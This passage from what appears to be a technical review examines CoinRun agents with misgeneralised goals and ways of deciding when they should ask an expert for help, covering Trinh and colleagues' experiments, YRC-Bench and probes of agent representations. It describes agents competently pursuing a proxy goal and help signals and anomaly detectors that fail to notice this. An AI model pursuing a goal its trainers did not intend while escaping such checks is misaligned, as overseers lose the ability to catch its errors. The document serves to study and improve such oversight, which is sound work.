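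Local generalisation is a demanding assumption in CoinRun. Two views of the same ledge halfway along a level can differ only in whether the coin is on it. Suppose the payoff is the chance of eventually collecting the coin. When the coin is there, the expert walks into it, for a payoff of 1. If the agent instead copied what the expert does when the coin is absent, it would jump onwards, for a payoff of, say, 0.2. Local generalisation then requires the two views to be at least 0.8/L apart. But they are nearly identical in pixels, and much closer to each other than to a view of the same ledge against a different background. So either L must be very large, which weakens the guarantee, or the distance must come from an encoding in which a small coin counts for more than a large change of background.

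Plaut and colleagues leave open whether standard OOD detection methods measure a suitable distance. In the later paper, they compare the requirement to having a perfect OOD detector, which does not yet exist.

### When two situations have the same representation

The latent representation is an obvious candidate for such an encoding, since training shaped it around the task. But it may put the two views of the ledge at a distance of zero, and then no help signal computed from it can separate them. This argument does not come from either paper, but it takes only one line. Let φ(s) be the latent representation of state s and h any formula for a help signal:

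if φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), then h(φ(s₁)) = h(φ(s₂))

If the network turns the views with and without the coin into the same list, (2.0, 0.3), then the logits, action probabilities, entropy and value forecast are the same for both, and so is the score of a Deep SVDD detector fitted to the latent representation. Any threshold on these signals therefore triggers a request at both ledges or at neither. If the agent passes 199 empty ledges for every ledge with a coin, it has to make 200 requests to get the one that matters. Asking at random with a probability that depends on the signal doesn't help, because that probability is also the same. An ensemble avoids the problem only if at least one member represents the two views differently.

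Exact equality is an extreme case. If the coin changes the list to (2.0, 0.4), a signal could respond to it, although ordinary changes of scenery might change the list much more. If the final layer ignores the second number, the action probabilities stay the same, and only a detector that takes the representation as input can react. Experiments are needed to show how much information about the coin a trained network retains.

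Raw images differ between the two ledges, so a detector that uses them could in principle tell the ledges apart, even though the coin is small.

Only memory lets the agent distinguish situations that may look the same in a single image, such as having just reached the right-hand wall and having been there for 50 steps. But if the agent stores only latent representations and the coin never affected any of them, its memory is the same with or without the coin until the level fails to end at the wall, which is too late for an early alarm. The proofs avoid this issue by assuming that the agent observes the whole state, whereas a CoinRun image shows only part of a level.

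### Goals that fit the same training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains formally why training reward may fail to determine an agent's goal. The paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but one of its lemmas applies to goals in general. In the paper, training situations are *ambiguous* between two goals if, in each of those situations, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. The second goal *substantially diverges* from the first if, in some situation, every policy that is optimal for the second does very badly by the first.

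The lemma assumes that a training method may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent with a misgeneralised goal. Friedl and colleagues prove this by considering an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly everywhere. Its actions in training are also optimal for the intended goal, so it earns full reward and the method may produce it. When the goals diverge, the agent competently pursues the wrong one. A CoinRun agent that always heads for the end of the level is close to this description.

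This lemma requires that no training level distinguish the two goals, whereas the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows a few that do. The lemma also assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over another that earns the same reward. Real training methods do favour some agents, as shown by the maze experiments with gems and lines, where most agents trained on a yellow line went for the yellow gem. Such a bias could favour the intended goal or the proxy, and the lemma does not predict which.

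Ambiguity also makes help signals hard to test. Designers who set a threshold using the training levels never see the agent's goal cause it to fail, so they cannot check whether the signal would respond to such a failure. However, agents that behave identically in training may differ internally. Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide feedback during training.

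The algorithm from the two papers on asking for help deals with ambiguity by learning from the expert instead of from reward. Suppose its candidate policies include "go right" and "go to the coin". On ordinary levels they propose the same actions, so the expert's answers fit both. When a coin appears halfway along a level, the agent asks for help because the situation is far from any in which the expert recommended the proposed action. The agent can do this without knowing which goal is correct, but only if the distance measure takes the coin's position into account.

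### From the proofs to a trained network

Only measurements on a trained network can show how closely it meets the proofs' assumptions. Besides the problem of distance, the novice in CoinRun differs from the idealised agent because it doesn't learn from help. The request protocol hands control to the expert but doesn't retrain the novice, so the novice may ask again at the next similar ledge, and there is no reason to expect its request rate to fall over time.

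The designers would also need to know a class of policies that contains the expert's, and the algorithm would have to keep a weight for each candidate. If the class has a VC dimension of 10, each input is a single number and the run lasts a million steps, the bound in the first paper allows for about 10⁵⁶ candidates. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

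## The direct test in CoinRun

The proofs describe an idealised agent, so only experiments can show whether simpler signals work for a trained one. Trinh and colleagues ran the most direct experiment and presented it in 2024 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. To their knowledge, nobody had previously studied help requests by an agent with a misgeneralised goal.

### How the test worked

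Trinh and colleagues trained the novice with PPO on standard CoinRun. They then trained the expert, a second PPO agent, on levels with the coin in random places. Because the expert answers immediately, they could try every method on 1,000 randomly generated levels.

The novice then played levels where the coin had been moved. At each request, the expert took one action, and then the novice resumed control unless the signal triggered another request.

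A run earned 10 points if the character touched the coin and 0 if it died or ran out of time, so an average reward of 8.5 means the character reached the coin in 85% of levels. With 1,000 levels, a figure like this has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

That margin is not negligible, because help can change the outcome in only a minority of levels. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut plots the average rewards from a later version of the experiment. They range only from about 8.2 to 9.6, including the unaided novice's. This suggests the novice reaches the coin without help in roughly four levels out of five, presumably because the coin often lies in its path. If the novice in the earlier experiment was similar, the methods could differ mainly on the remaining 200 or so levels.

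The researchers plotted average reward against request rate because the cost of an expert's time relative to the harm from a mistake varies so much between applications. Each threshold gives one point, and a range of thresholds gives a curve. If one method's curve is higher than another's at every request rate, that method makes better use of the expert, however expensive the expert's time is, though designers still have to choose a threshold.

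### Requests based on action probabilities

All five action-based signals (largest probability, largest logit, sampled probability, sampled logit and entropy) raised the score above the unaided novice's, even when they triggered very few requests. In a summary for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Trinh and colleagues answer "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can mitigate goal misgeneralisation, but add that current methods have substantial weaknesses.

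However, beating the unaided novice is a weak test of the signals, because a competent expert's actions tend to raise the score regardless of which signal is used.

The five signals did not differ significantly from one another. Two of them use the logits directly, so they could have reflected a drop in the overall level of the logits that left the probabilities unchanged. Either no such drop occurred, or it was no more useful than the probabilities.

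In individual runs, the novice asked for help most often at the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, although the coin's position was the only real difference from training. The researchers suggest that the novice may detect at the wall that there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected.

The novice's policy depends on the current observation, so without some form of memory the network cannot detect that the level should have ended by now. A simpler explanation is that the view from right up against the wall is unfamiliar. During training the level ended as soon as the character touched the coin, so the novice had little or no practice choosing an action from there. Its probabilities might spread out for that reason alone, with no reaction to the missing coin.

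The number of requests at the wall also depends on how long the character stays there. Suppose it jumps over the coin, reaches the wall at step 100 and stays there until time runs out at step 1,000. Even a signal that triggered requests equally often everywhere would trigger 90% of them at the wall. So a count of requests by location does not show on its own that the signal responds to the wall.

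At the same request rates, the action-based signals did clearly worse than asking at random. A signal that triggered requests independently and equally often everywhere would have matched the random baseline, so the action-based signals must have distributed their requests badly.

The request rates stayed very close to the chosen percentiles, which suggests that moving the coin barely changed the novice's overall confidence. The rates also limit how often the novice can have lost confidence at the wall. If the character spent the last 900 of 1,000 steps at the wall in one level in five, and the signal triggered a request on each of those steps, the average request rate across levels would be at least 18%, even with a threshold at the 5th percentile.

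Trinh and colleagues found nothing like that, so either confidence at the wall must have dropped only some of the time, or the expert's actions must have soon moved the character away.

### Requests based on unusual observations

Because action probabilities led to late requests, Trinh and colleagues tried using the observations instead. They expected Deep SVDD to give high scores to views of a coin in the middle of a level, which would let the novice ask for help as soon as the coin appeared.

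Both versions of the detector did better than the action-based signals, clearly so with the novice's latent representation as input but only barely with raw images. The researchers suggest that the raw-image result was weak because the coin is small.

Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the latent detector's requests for help and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level, so these results do not show that the detector recognised displaced coins. It made requests throughout the level rather than just at the end, so the expert received some of them before the character had passed the coin.

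This also explains why the latent detector scored higher than the raw-image detector, even though the raw image certainly contains the coin and the latent representation may not. If neither detector was responding to the coin, the difference must come from something else, most likely how the requests were spread over the level.

The random baseline significantly outperformed the action-based signals and did about as well as the two detectors. The latent detector's results were closest to the baseline's. The raw-image detector probably does somewhat worse than the baseline, because it only barely beat the action-based signals, which the baseline beat clearly.

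### Why asking at random works

If the novice asks with probability *p* at each step, the chance that it makes no request in *k* steps is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that the expert supplies at least one action is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the novice asks for help on 10% of steps, the chance of at least one expert action in the ten-step window before the character would jump over the coin is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The table gives the chance for other request rates and window lengths.

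| Request rate | 5-step window | 10-step window | 20-step window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| Any rate, but only at the wall | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a signal triggers requests only at the wall, the expert can't act in time, however many requests there are. Trinh and colleagues explain their result similarly. They suspect that asking at random leads to more requests in the beginning and middle of the level, when the expert can still guide the character to the right spot.

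Random asking can also beat a signal whose requests are unrelated to the wall. A signal tends to have similar values on similar images, so its requests often come in clusters. Suppose a signal requests help on 20 steps in a row and then not for the next 180. Its request rate is 10%, but if the clusters are unrelated to the coin, a ten-step window contains a request only 14.5% of the time. A cluster that coincides with the window gives the expert control for several steps, but random requests reach far more windows.

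The 65% figure is an upper estimate of how often the expert would prevent the mistake, because one expert action may not be enough. In a ten-step window with a 10% request rate, the chance of at least two expert actions is 26%, and the chance of at least three is 7%. If the outcome depends on a single step, such as the one on which the character jumps, the chance that the expert acts on that step is 10%. The number of actions the expert typically needs depends on the terrain. On a flat stretch, one step back might change little, while at the edge of a ledge, one different action can determine where the character lands.

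Random asking still wastes most of its requests. At a request rate of 10%, the novice makes about 20 requests in a 200-step level, and on average only one falls in the crucial ten-step window. A perfectly timed signal could give the expert control of the whole window with ten requests, or 5% of steps. So random asking succeeds mainly because the signals are poorly timed.

### Two oracle policies

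To find out how much better a request rule could be, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two oracle coordination policies on levels with displaced coins. One takes the image as input, and the other takes the novice's latent representation.

Both oracles did far better than every other method, including random asking, and even beat the expert playing alone on the kind of levels it had trained on. The expert is therefore not perfect, and a policy that can choose between two imperfect players can avoid some of the errors of each. The gap between the oracles and the help signals therefore overstates what a perfect detector of misgeneralised goals could gain. Some of the oracles' advantage may come from avoiding deaths that have nothing to do with the coin.

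The two oracles asked for help in different situations:

| Input to the oracle | Request rate with the coin present | Request rate with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Novice's latent representation | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The image oracle asked for help only when the coin was present, and even then it left the novice in control on nearly nine steps out of ten. If the coin is in view for 20 steps, that is about two requests. A few well-timed expert actions were apparently enough, which is encouraging for the request protocol itself.

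The latent oracle's requests were, if anything, evidence that the coin was not in view. If the coin were in view on one step in five, the image oracle would ask for help on about 2% of all steps, always with the coin in view. The latent oracle would ask on about 12% of all steps, and the coin would be in view for only one in ten of those requests.

Trinh and colleagues found that the latent oracle tended to ask for help near ledges, where it matters whether the character jumps and how far. Many of the oracles' training levels had the coin on a ledge, so asking there is a good strategy even for a policy that cannot detect coins, because the expert will choose the landing that leads to the coin if there is one.

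### Whether the coin is missing from the representation

Trinh and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the agent's internal state appears not to represent the coin at all. If they are right, no signal based on that state can distinguish a ledge with a coin from one without.

The latent oracle is good evidence for this. Training rewarded it for getting the character to the coin, so it should have learned to use information about the coin if that information was easy to extract. The latent detector's requests were also unrelated to displaced coins. Both findings fit earlier evidence from Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues that their agents barely responded to a visible coin.

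But the request rates alone do not establish that the coin is missing from the representation. The latent oracle asked for help about half as often when the coin was present as when it was absent. This difference could arise because the representation contains some trace of the coin. It could also arise in a policy that cannot detect the coin if the scenery varies with the coin, for instance if views with a coin contain fewer difficult jumps. To separate these explanations, one could erase the coin from an image, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the oracle's probability of asking changes.

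A policy may also ignore information that is present in its input. Asking at ledges worked well, so once the oracle had learned to do that, it may have had little to gain from extracting a faint trace of the coin. A more direct approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether a coin is in view. Trinh and colleagues instead relied on the behaviour of the oracle and the detector.

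They also took the representation only from the network's penultimate layer. The image contains the coin, so any loss of information about it must happen between the first layer and the penultimate one. An earlier layer could retain enough information for a help signal even if the penultimate layer does not.

The experiment supports the conclusion that training may discard a feature when another is enough to earn the reward. The researchers conclude more broadly that PPO fails to capture features that are not immediately relevant to reward, but in CoinRun the coin was the only source of reward. The agent just didn't need it as a cue, because running right always led to it. The researchers also conclude that a good request strategy must suit the particular training algorithm. Because they tested only PPO, they cannot show this, or that the problem is specific to PPO.

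Even if the representation does not contain the coin, that cannot fully explain why the help signals did badly, because the latent oracle had the same input as the latent detector and did far better. The oracle also had experience of the new levels, where it could learn to ask for help at ledges. Ledges were common in training too, so a detector of unfamiliar observations would not be expected to flag them. The latent representation did contain a useful cue for asking early, but the detector could not have learned from the training levels that the cue was useful.

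### What happens when the expert keeps control

The protocol may have put late requests at a disadvantage because each request brings only one expert action. When the character is at the wall and the coin is behind it, the expert has to walk the character back. But once the character has moved away from the wall, the novice is in a familiar situation again and is likely to run right.

Suppose the expert always moves the character one step left and the novice always moves it one step right. If the expert acts on 10% of steps, the character moves a net eight steps to the right in every ten. To bring the character back to the coin, the expert would have to act on more than half the steps along the way. If the signal triggered requests only near the wall, the character would go back and forth there until time ran out, unless the coin were within a few steps.

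The experiment may therefore understate the value of a late request. Trinh and colleagues mention longer periods of help as future work, mainly because these would reduce the overhead of switching control back and forth.

Czempin and colleagues (2026), who include most of the original researchers, have since tested a version in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level after the first request. Plaut, who worked on both experiments, reports that the two best methods in CoinRun were the largest-probability signal and a rule that asks for help with a fixed probability at each step. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than randomly choosing at the start of each level whether the expert should play all of it.

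The largest-probability signal had clearly lost to step-by-step random asking, but now it tied with it for first place. This would be expected if the signal triggered requests late and those requests were wasted under the original protocol, because an expert who takes over permanently at the wall can walk all the way back to the coin. But the comparison between the two experiments isn't controlled, since other details may have changed. Plaut also describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best.

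Step-by-step random asking also works differently under the new protocol. If the novice asks with a probability of 0.5% at each step, the formula above gives a 26% chance that it has handed over control after 60 steps, 92% after 500 and over 99% after 1,000. A novice that reaches the coin quickly will usually finish the level alone, while one stuck at the wall will almost certainly hand over. The rule therefore acts as a rough timer, which Plaut compares to the reasoning that someone who has worked on a task for a while without solving it should probably ask for help.

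However, with lasting handovers, an unnecessary request takes up the expert's time for the rest of the level, rather than for one step as in the original protocol. If a signal has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps, the novice hands over control in 87% of ordinary 200-step levels. That figure would be lower if false alarms clustered, but a threshold that suits one-step help could still be far too sensitive for permanent handovers.

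Trinh and colleagues had not tested an ensemble, so its poor result here adds to their findings. The result fits the earlier expectation that networks trained on the same levels would mostly agree as they passed the coin. Plaut instead suggests that the ensemble and Deep SVDD failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers usually develop OOD detection methods for.

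Plaut also points out that the timer-like rule succeeds only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He proposes a version of the game in which the character dies when it achieves the wrong goal. Asking for help at the wall would then be too late, so only methods that make the novice ask earlier could score well.

### How far the result carries

Testing on 1,000 levels shows how reliably the results hold across levels, but not across agents. Trinh and colleagues describe training one novice, and a second one trained the same way might have learned something slightly different, as happened in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments. Most CoinRun agents probably learn to run to the right, since Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues obtained similar behaviour with different training algorithms, but the points at which a novice is uncertain could vary more between agents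 than its goal.

The simulated expert is also more convenient than a human one. It responds within a single time step, never tires and can act sensibly from any position when it takes over. A person who took over for one step at a time would need a moment to understand each situation, and would lose patience with a novice that asked for help on 10% of steps. The simulated expert's errors also affect the scores, so a better expert might change the size of the gaps between methods.

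Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the experiment as an alternative to their own training method for cases where no level available before deployment separates the true goal from the proxy. The CoinRun results suggest that an expert's help is valuable in such cases, but that under one-step help, using the novice's internal signals to decide when to request it worked no better than chance.

No independent group appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. The benchmark by Danesh and colleagues includes CoinRun, but its new levels make the game harder instead of changing only the coin's position, so a novice can fail on them for lack of skill.

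## Comparisons across nineteen environments

Results from a single game don't show whether asking at random is hard to beat in general. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten ways of deciding when to ask for help in 19 environments, with 1,600 test tasks in each. It is the journal version of the preprint that introduced the coordination policy μ. YRC stands for "yield and request control", the choice such a policy makes at every step. In most of the environments, the new tasks are harder versions of the old ones, so the novice probably fails for lack of skill, and the results are mainly evidence about capability failure.

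### The tasks and the experts

The environments come from three existing collections.

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | New tasks | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 puzzles on a grid | Small or simple layouts | Larger or more complex layouts | PPO agent trained on the new tasks |
| Procgen | 11 video games, including CoinRun | Easy levels | Hard levels | PPO agent trained on the new tasks |
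| CLIPort | 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm that follows written instructions | Familiar shapes and colours | Unfamiliar shapes and colours | Hand-written program |

The novices in MiniGrid and Procgen are also PPO agents. In CLIPort, which accounts for five of the 19 environments, the novices learned from 100 demonstrations rather than from reward.

Procgen's designers built it to measure how well agents cope with new levels of the same game. In OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* experiments, agents trained for 200 million time steps on between 100 and 100,000 levels and then played levels they had not seen. Danesh and colleagues use 11 of the 16 games and change the difficulty as well. In the AIcrowd forum thread *Could you confirm that distribution_mode is hard?*, denys88 quoted a starter kit that describes "easy" and "hard" as variants of the levels, with the easy ones taking fewer time steps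 to solve. In CoinRun, the coin is at the end of the level in both variants, so a novice that has learned only to run right still heads for the coin, and its wrong goal does no harm.

duo-ai's *Problem setting*, part of the documentation for a software package on the same problem, describes designing a request rule without the expert or the new tasks as the most difficult version, because the rule has to work in an unfamiliar environment and with an unfamiliar collaborator.

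### What a request costs

Each step the expert takes subtracts α·R̄ from the reward, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step. Danesh and colleagues calculate R̄ by letting the expert play alone and dividing its average return by the average length of its runs. In the earlier example, with R̄ at 0.1 and α at 0.5, twenty requests subtract 1 point. If completing the task is worth 10 points, those requests are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points.

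A penalty for every step of help also means that late help loses more points. If the coin in CoinRun were halfway along a level and the expert needed ten steps to steer the character into it, the penalty would be 0.5 points. If the expert had to walk the character back 100 steps from the right-hand wall, the penalty would be 5 points, half the reward for the coin.

The benchmark does not penalize handovers between the novice and the expert. The duo-ai package subtracts a second weight β times a base penalty for each handover. Suppose the base penalty is 0.1, the weights on requests and handovers are both 0.5, and a run lasts 200 steps. A novice that asks at random on 10% of steps loses about 1 point for 20 requests and another 1.8 points for about 36 handovers. A single block of 20 expert steps also loses 1 point for requests, but only 0.1 for its two handovers. Random asking therefore looks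 better in the benchmark than it would if the benchmark penalized handovers.

### One score for many prices

Since users will set α differently, Danesh and colleagues measure each method's average return at six values of α, from 1/6 to 1. They plot the six averages against α and use the area under the curve as the method's score. A method scores well if its return is high both when the penalty for asking for help is small and when it is large.

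An expert that plays every step loses a share α of its return, so it keeps 42% on average across the six values of α. A novice that never asks for help therefore scores higher on average if it earns more than 42% of the expert's full return.

To estimate the uncertainty in the score, the researchers draw 256 of the 1,600 results at each value of α, recompute the area and repeat this 1,000 times. Averages of 256 results vary more than twice as much as averages of 1,600, so small real differences can look like ties. The estimate also covers only the variation in which tasks came up in the test, not the possibility that another novice, trained the same way, would fail in different places.

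### A rehearsal with a half-trained novice

Danesh and colleagues choose each threshold, or the probability for random asking, in a trial run that uses other agents and tasks in place of the real ones.

| Role | In the real test | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that may need help | The novice | A half-trained copy of the novice |
| Expert | The expert | The fully trained novice |
| Tasks | New tasks | Training tasks |

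In MiniGrid and Procgen, the copy gets half the novice's training. In CLIPort, it learns from 10 demonstrations instead of 100. For a signal based on the logits, the researchers try 11 thresholds in the rehearsal and use the one that earns the most reward.

The copy should fail about as badly on the training tasks as the novice will on the new ones, but Danesh and colleagues accept a loose match. They require the copy's average return on the training tasks to be at most half the novice's return there and at most five times the novice's return on the new tasks. Suppose the novice earns 8 points on the training tasks and 1 point on the new ones. A copy that earns 4 points on the training tasks meets both conditions, although that is four times what the novice earns on the new tasks. A threshold that suits this copy could trigger far too few requests for help when applied to the real novice.

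Checking the match requires knowing how the novice will score on the new tasks. The researchers consider this a minimal assumption, since nobody could predict how a request rule will do without some idea of how much performance will drop. But designers won't have that score when a failure is unexpected.

The researchers left out environments for which they could not build a suitable copy. They say in a preprint footnote that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of the excluded environments. The remaining 19 are therefore a favourable sample for this way of choosing thresholds.

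The rehearsal is even less suitable for misgeneralised goals. A half-trained CoinRun agent misjudges jumps and runs into monsters. Its action probabilities may well spread out before these mistakes, so the rehearsal should favour signals that respond to that spread. The fully trained novice, acting as the expert, runs right, which is correct in the rehearsal because the coin is always at the end of the level. Neither agent has to choose between the coin and the end of the level. A signal that responded only to displaced coins would therefore never trigger a request in the rehearsal, and would appear useless.

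The scores would not match either. Judging from Plaut's plot, a CoinRun novice still earns about 8.2 points out of 10 when the coin has moved. Under the first condition, its stand-in could earn at most 5, so the rehearsal would use an agent that fails at least half the time to represent one that usually succeeds. It would probably overstate how much help is worth requesting.

### No reliable winner

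Three of the ten methods follow fixed rules: always ask, never ask, or toss a fair coin at each step. A fourth asks at random with a probability chosen in the rehearsal. Five use signals computed from the logits, and the last is Deep SVDD, which detects unusual observations.

Danesh and colleagues found that no method scored highest in more than 3 of the 19 environments. We might expect wins to be spread this evenly if the methods did not differ. Even if each environment's winner were drawn at random from ten equally good methods, at least one method would win four or more environments about 80% of the time. Some methods may still be better in particular environments, but these results do little to help a designer choose a signal for a new environment.

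Random asking did surprisingly well and beat the more sophisticated methods in several environments. The CoinRun study's explanation, that the novice asked mostly at the wall, can't account for this because most of the 19 environments have no equivalent place.

One possible reason is that a probability carries over to new tasks better than a threshold does. A novice that asks with a probability of 20% will ask on about 20% of steps in any task. A threshold that produces a 20% request rate in the rehearsal might produce 2% or 90% on the new tasks, depending on how the signal's values shift. An informative signal could then score worse than random asking just because it triggered far too many or too few requests. The benchmark's score can't show whether this happened, because it combines how often the novice asks with how well it times its requests. Trinh and colleagues could separate the two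 in CoinRun by comparing methods at equal request rates.

### Where simple signals came close to the oracle

In three environments, simple help signals did about as well as the oracle coordination policy, which trains with the real expert on the new tasks.

DoorKey is a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The novice trained on a 5-by-5 grid and then moved to an 8-by-8 one. Asking for help whenever the largest logit was low did as well as the oracle. Danesh and colleagues attribute this to the expert stepping in before the novice made serious mistakes.

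In LavaGap, another MiniGrid puzzle, the agent has to get past lava that kills it on contact. The margin signal came close to the oracle, and so did a Deep SVDD detector that takes both the latent representation and the action probabilities. The researchers think the novice was confident on ordinary squares and uncertain at the edge of the lava. Help is useless after the agent has touched the lava, so both signals must have triggered enough requests before contact.

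In the third case, the Procgen game Climber, the logit-based signals were statistically indistinguishable from the oracle, although the novice had trained only on easy levels. According to the researchers, the novice handled difficult obstacles that resembled those in training and left new arrangements of gaps to the expert.

So a network's outputs can indicate trouble in time for an expert to help. But in all three environments the intended goal stayed the same and the route to it became harder, which is when we would most expect a novice to hesitate.

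### Logit-based signals against Deep SVDD

In their February 2025 preprint, Danesh and colleagues reported that logit-based signals significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. They advised practitioners to reconsider the assumption that complex detectors are safer. Figures from a preprint are provisional, so this count is a weak basis for choosing a signal.

The count also conflicts with the CoinRun study, where a Deep SVDD detector using the latent representation did clearly better than the action-based signals but no better than chance. Neither family has a dependable advantage across both studies.

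It is too early to conclude that unusual observations are a poor basis for requests, because Danesh and colleagues tested only one detector of this kind, Deep SVDD, with default settings. The preprint is also inconsistent about when the novice hands over control. In the main text, it does so when an observation is far from the familiar ones, but in the appendix it does so when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold, which would mean asking for help in the most ordinary situations. This may only be an error in the description.

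### Why the oracles did better

An oracle coordination policy improved substantially on the best ordinary method in 10 of the 19 environments. To find out why, Danesh and colleagues split each method into a proposer, which generates candidate request rules, and a validator, which picks one of them. A method can fail because none of the candidates is good or because the validator picks the wrong one. For a logit-based signal, the proposer supplies the 11 thresholds and the rehearsal is the validator.

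The researchers replaced each part in turn. When they chose among the same candidates under the real test conditions instead of in the rehearsal, most scores barely improved. In the preprint, Danesh and colleagues name two notable exceptions, the combat game Bossfight and CoinRun. So the rehearsal led to a poor choice in CoinRun, even though the coin had not moved and the only change was harder levels. The large gains came from replacing the candidates with request rules trained on the new tasks with PPO.

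Danesh and colleagues conclude that thresholds are too simple a class of rules. A neural network can express a rule such as "ask near ledges, unless the next platform is close", but a threshold on one number cannot. In the preprint's CLIPort task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, an oracle that received only the novice's action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best ordinary methods, which also used the novice's outputs, scored 0.73. The action probabilities must therefore contain useful information that a threshold on a single summary of them misses.

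However, besides having a flexible rule, the oracle had practised on the new tasks with the real expert, so it could learn where this novice fails and where this expert's help is worth requesting. The latent oracle learned to ask at ledges in CoinRun through this sort of practice. A neural network that learned its request rule from the training tasks alone would be as flexible but lack that experience. The experiment does not show how much of the gap such a network could close.

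### Raw observations and the novice's own features

Danesh and colleagues trained oracles on the same input combinations they used for Deep SVDD. In 15 of the 19 environments, oracles that received the raw observation outperformed oracles limited to the novice's internal information. The researchers infer that a novice trained only to perform tasks alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is both helpful and easy to extract.

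The result is only indirect evidence for the suspicion that training discards features that matter for help requests. The oracle's advantage could come from using the image to learn about the game itself, such as which obstacles this novice handles badly, even if the novice has no trace of uncertainty about them. The latent representation may also contain the relevant facts, but in a form that is hard to use.

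The advantage of raw observations was smaller in MiniGrid than in Procgen and CLIPort. A MiniGrid observation is a short symbolic description of the grid, and Danesh and colleagues suggest that the novice's representation already captures most of what matters in it. An image of a Procgen level contains far more detail, so training has more to discard.

This does not mean that a designer should give raw images to a detector. The oracle learned from its reward which parts of the image to use, but Deep SVDD has no such guidance and may respond to unfamiliar scenery. In the CoinRun study, the raw-image detector did worse than the latent one.

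### Applying the results to misgeneralised goals

The successes in DoorKey, LavaGap and Climber are the hardest results to apply to a novice with a misgeneralised goal. They depend on the novice's network reacting when the novice lacks the skills to handle a situation, and a novice pursuing the wrong goal may never meet such a situation. The finding that random asking works well is safer to apply, since Trinh and colleagues found the same thing when they moved the coin.

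Some of the CLIPort failures may be closer to misgeneralised goals. A robot arm told to put a block of an unfamiliar colour into a bowl might pick up the wrong block and place it neatly. This would look like competent pursuit of the wrong goal, but the arm might equally have failed to understand the colour word. In the preprint, Danesh and colleagues report that no ordinary method came near even the weakest oracle on any CLIPort task. They do not sort the novice's failures by type, so their results do not show whether wrong goals caused the poor performance.

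A benchmark for goal misgeneralisation would have to keep the difficulty constant and change only whether the proxy leads to the intended goal. It would also need a different rehearsal, with a stand-in that is skilful but pursues the wrong goal. To build that stand-in, the designers would need tasks where the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. They could also add those tasks to the novice's training, which greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun.

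Designers could still choose a signal by testing it on a wrong goal they know about, and hope it also works for one they have not foreseen. For example, they could choose a signal in a maze with the cheese moved and then use it in CoinRun. The benchmark gives little reason to expect this to work, because the best method changed so often from one environment to the next.

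## What the network represents, and whether training can change it

Several groups have searched the networks of trained agents, mostly in maze and puzzle games, for the representation of a goal object that an early alarm would depend on. Some found a clear representation, but building an alarm from it would take more work.

### Three claims about a goal object

| Claim | How researchers test it | What it would mean for help requests |
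|---|---|---|
| The network encodes the object | Train a probe to find the object in the activations | Some formula applied to the activations could respond to the object |
| The policy uses that information | Change the activations and see whether the actions change | The object can also affect signals based on action probabilities |
| A detector fitted to ordinary levels would notice that the object has moved | Run the detector on levels with displaced objects | The agent could ask for help although nobody foresaw the change |

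A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. It might answer "cheese" if the total is above zero and "no cheese" otherwise. Researchers train it on examples for which they know the right answer, without changing the agent's network. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a simple form.

Researchers test whether the policy uses the information by overwriting some activations while the network computes an action. If the action changes as predicted, those activations influence it. *Attribution* is a weaker test that takes less computation. It estimates how strongly each pixel influences an output, usually by calculating how much the output would change if the pixel changed very slightly.

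Success on both tests would not guarantee that a detector works. Suppose a latent representation has 256 numbers that vary independently on ordinary levels, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a displaced coin raises one of them by 3. A probe that has learned to read that number is right about 93% of the time. A detector that sums the squared deviations of all 256 numbers gets about 256 on ordinary levels, give or take 23, and the coin adds only about 9. If its threshold flags 5% of ordinary observations, it flags only about 10% of those with a displaced coin. The probe does better because it was trained to detect displaced coins.

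### Attribution in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps for the critic's forecast in CoinRun, on ordinary levels and on levels where the coin had been moved. On both, the end wall had a large influence, and the coin, monsters and buzzsaws occasionally did too. They looked only at the size of the influence because its direction was hard to interpret (a buzzsaw could appear to raise the forecast). They concluded that the wall seems to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

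The maps are consistent with the team's other finding, that a visible coin did not discernibly change the critic's average forecast. However, the forecast is a single number, so the coin could leave it unchanged and still affect other parts of the representation that the critic shares with the actor.

An earlier paper, *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), had given the coin a larger role in its analysis of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. Attribution suggested that the coin raised the forecast, and one of the features it identified in the network clearly responded to coins. Members of Langosco's team then applied the same tools to levels with displaced coins, where the coin generally no longer raised the forecast. Several features responded to images containing coins, often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but no single feature responded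 to coins regardless of their surroundings. The team considered this part of the analysis inconclusive.

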